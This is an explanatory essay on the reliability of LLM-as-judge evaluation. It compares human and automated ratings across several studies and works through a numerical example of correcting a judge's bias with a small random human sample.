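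In a study of Indian health chatbots, Hamna and colleagues had both people and automated judges rate answers and choose between them. Twenty-three native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam judged three models' answers to 810 questions written by community members, such as whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue fever. For each answer, raters chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also saw the answers in pairs and picked the one they personally preferred. The automated judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same tasks. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, was also one of the three models being tested.

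The two judges' ratings had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's ratings. The judges gave nearly everything high marks, while people's scores varied much more. In the pairwise choices, people preferred Alibaba's Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M gave the most wins to Qwen3 rather than to itself. People and both judges put Llama 3.1 405B last.

The narrow confidence intervals show that the correlation between people's and judges' ratings is low, but not why. Hamna and colleagues conclude that people and judges genuinely disagree, but the correlation would also be low if two people would often have rated the same answer differently. The different winners in the pairwise task are better evidence of genuine disagreement, since random disagreement tends to cancel out over hundreds of choices. Neither the people nor the judges are a reliable authority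 on medical accuracy, because the raters weren't doctors and went by general knowledge.

An automated judge can also be consistent without being right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges by having each score 300 responses three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so inconsistency among them can't explain the low correlations. But the judges were much weaker than current ones, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

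Other studies report much closer agreement between people and automated judges. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese redid about 100 of an automated judge's pairwise comparisons. Kappa between the person and the judge was 0.63 to 0.66. When neither declared a tie, they chose the same response 88% to 93% of the time. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

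### The case for replacing crowd workers

Reiter, a text generation researcher, argued in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* (2024) that ratings and rankings by crowd workers or students are the kind of human evaluation that language models can most easily replace. Reiter thinks an evaluation is good if it predicts how real users will experience a system. Many crowd studies fail to do this because of poor design or careless work. Even a well-run study relies on the opinions of people who may have little in common with the system's users.

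Reiter would keep human evaluation for harder questions. Experts who mark errors in legal or medical texts find problems that a model would probably miss, although models could take over some of this work once experts have established what to look for. Only a trial with users can show whether a system achieves its purpose. Reiter's group ran a randomised trial of software that wrote personalised letters to help people stop smoking, and found that it didn't work. Reiter also makes an exception for ratings of subtle qualities such as safety, if the raters are experts or representative users. The Indian study fits that exception, since its raters were the kind of people who might use a health chatbot.

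Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, also think many human ratings are poor but draw the opposite conclusion. Researchers usually defend an automated judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. If the human scores don't measure what they should, a high correlation only shows that the judge has the same fault.

Their main example is SummEval, the dataset of news summaries in which crowd and expert scores for overall quality were almost unrelated. SummEval's human raters scored five summaries at a time for fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition based on well-written, grammatical sentences. Researchers who tested automated judges on SummEval gave them different tasks from the human raters. One team used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency, and another asked which of two summaries was more fluent without defining the word.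 Because the questions differed so much, a correlation between the judges' answers and the human ratings is hard to interpret.

Both arguments are convincing about bad crowd work, but a developer who drops human ratings in favor of an automated judge still needs evidence that the judge is better. For qualities such as tone, that evidence has to come from people at some point. Chehbouni and colleagues' criticism is therefore a reason to collect fewer human judgments with more care, using the same criterion and answer options for people and the judge.

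### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can use a small sample of human judgments both to check an automated judge and to correct its results. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 5,000 prompts and chooses A 60% of the time. The researchers pick 400 of the prompts at random and have people compare the models' outputs without seeing the judge's choices.

| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Total |
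|---|---|---|---|
| People chose A | 196 | 20 | 216 |
| People chose B | 52 | 132 | 184 |
| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

The judge and the people agree on 328 of the 400 pairs, or 82%. Kappa is 0.63, about the same as in *Who Pays More for Safety?*. But when they disagree, the judge usually favours A. It chose A in 62% of the sample and people chose A in 54%, so it overstates A's win rate by eight points. The researchers subtract this from the result for all 5,000 prompts:

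corrected win rate = 60% + (54% − 62%) = 52%

The corrected figure is lower than the 54% from people alone because the 400 prompts happened to suit A slightly better than the full set did. The judge's results show this, since it chose A for 62% of those prompts but 60% of the full set. Statisticians call a modern version of this method prediction-powered inference.

Without the correction, the researchers would report 60% with a margin of error of 1.4 points, which looks like a certain win for A. The corrected estimate is 52%, and its margin is about 4.2 points because it has to include the uncertainty about the judge's bias. That range includes 50%, so the result doesn't show which model people prefer.

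The judge still saves some work. The 400 human choices alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and reducing it to 4.2 without the judge would take about 550. If the judge and the people had agreed on 95% of pairs, the margin would have been about 2.5 points, which would take roughly 1,500 human choices without the judge. Automated judgments therefore save a lot of human work only when the judge is already very good.

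A correction to automated scores that works for one model may be wrong for another. In *T2R-bench* (2025), people and an automated method scored reports based on tables of industrial data. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.908, but the automated scores were lower by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.2 for reports written by people. Adding the same number of points to every automated score would still leave the human writers too low relative to the models. The researchers would need a sample of human ratings for each system, or a sample of human choices for each pair of systems if they use pairwise comparisons.

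The sample must also be random. If people judge only short or easy items, they may miss the judge's bias on long ones. The correction only brings the result closer to what the human raters would have said about every item. If raters prefer confident answers with errors, the corrected win rate will include that preference.

Human samples in recent work are often too small for separate corrections. *CompareDR* (2026) compares nine systems that write research reports. An automated judge compared each of the 36 pairs of systems on 323 guidelines in both orders, for a total of 23,256 judgments. One person judged 80 pairs of reports to check the results. That is enough for a rough estimate of overall agreement, but it averages only about two human judgments for each pair of systems.

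*ActReview* (2026), a study of models that write peer reviews, had two people with reviewing experience judge 200 items under the same rules as the automated judge, GPT-5.4. The two people made the same choice 93% of the time, and the researchers averaged their answers when they differed. Having two people judge each item shows how much they agree with each other, which makes it easier to tell whether a mismatch with the automated judge comes from an error by that judge.

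Readers need details about an automated grader to decide how far to trust its scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to name the grading model and state whether they checked it against people or another automated grader. If they used people, it asks for the number of graders, their qualifications, the level of agreement, and whether the check covered every item or only some.
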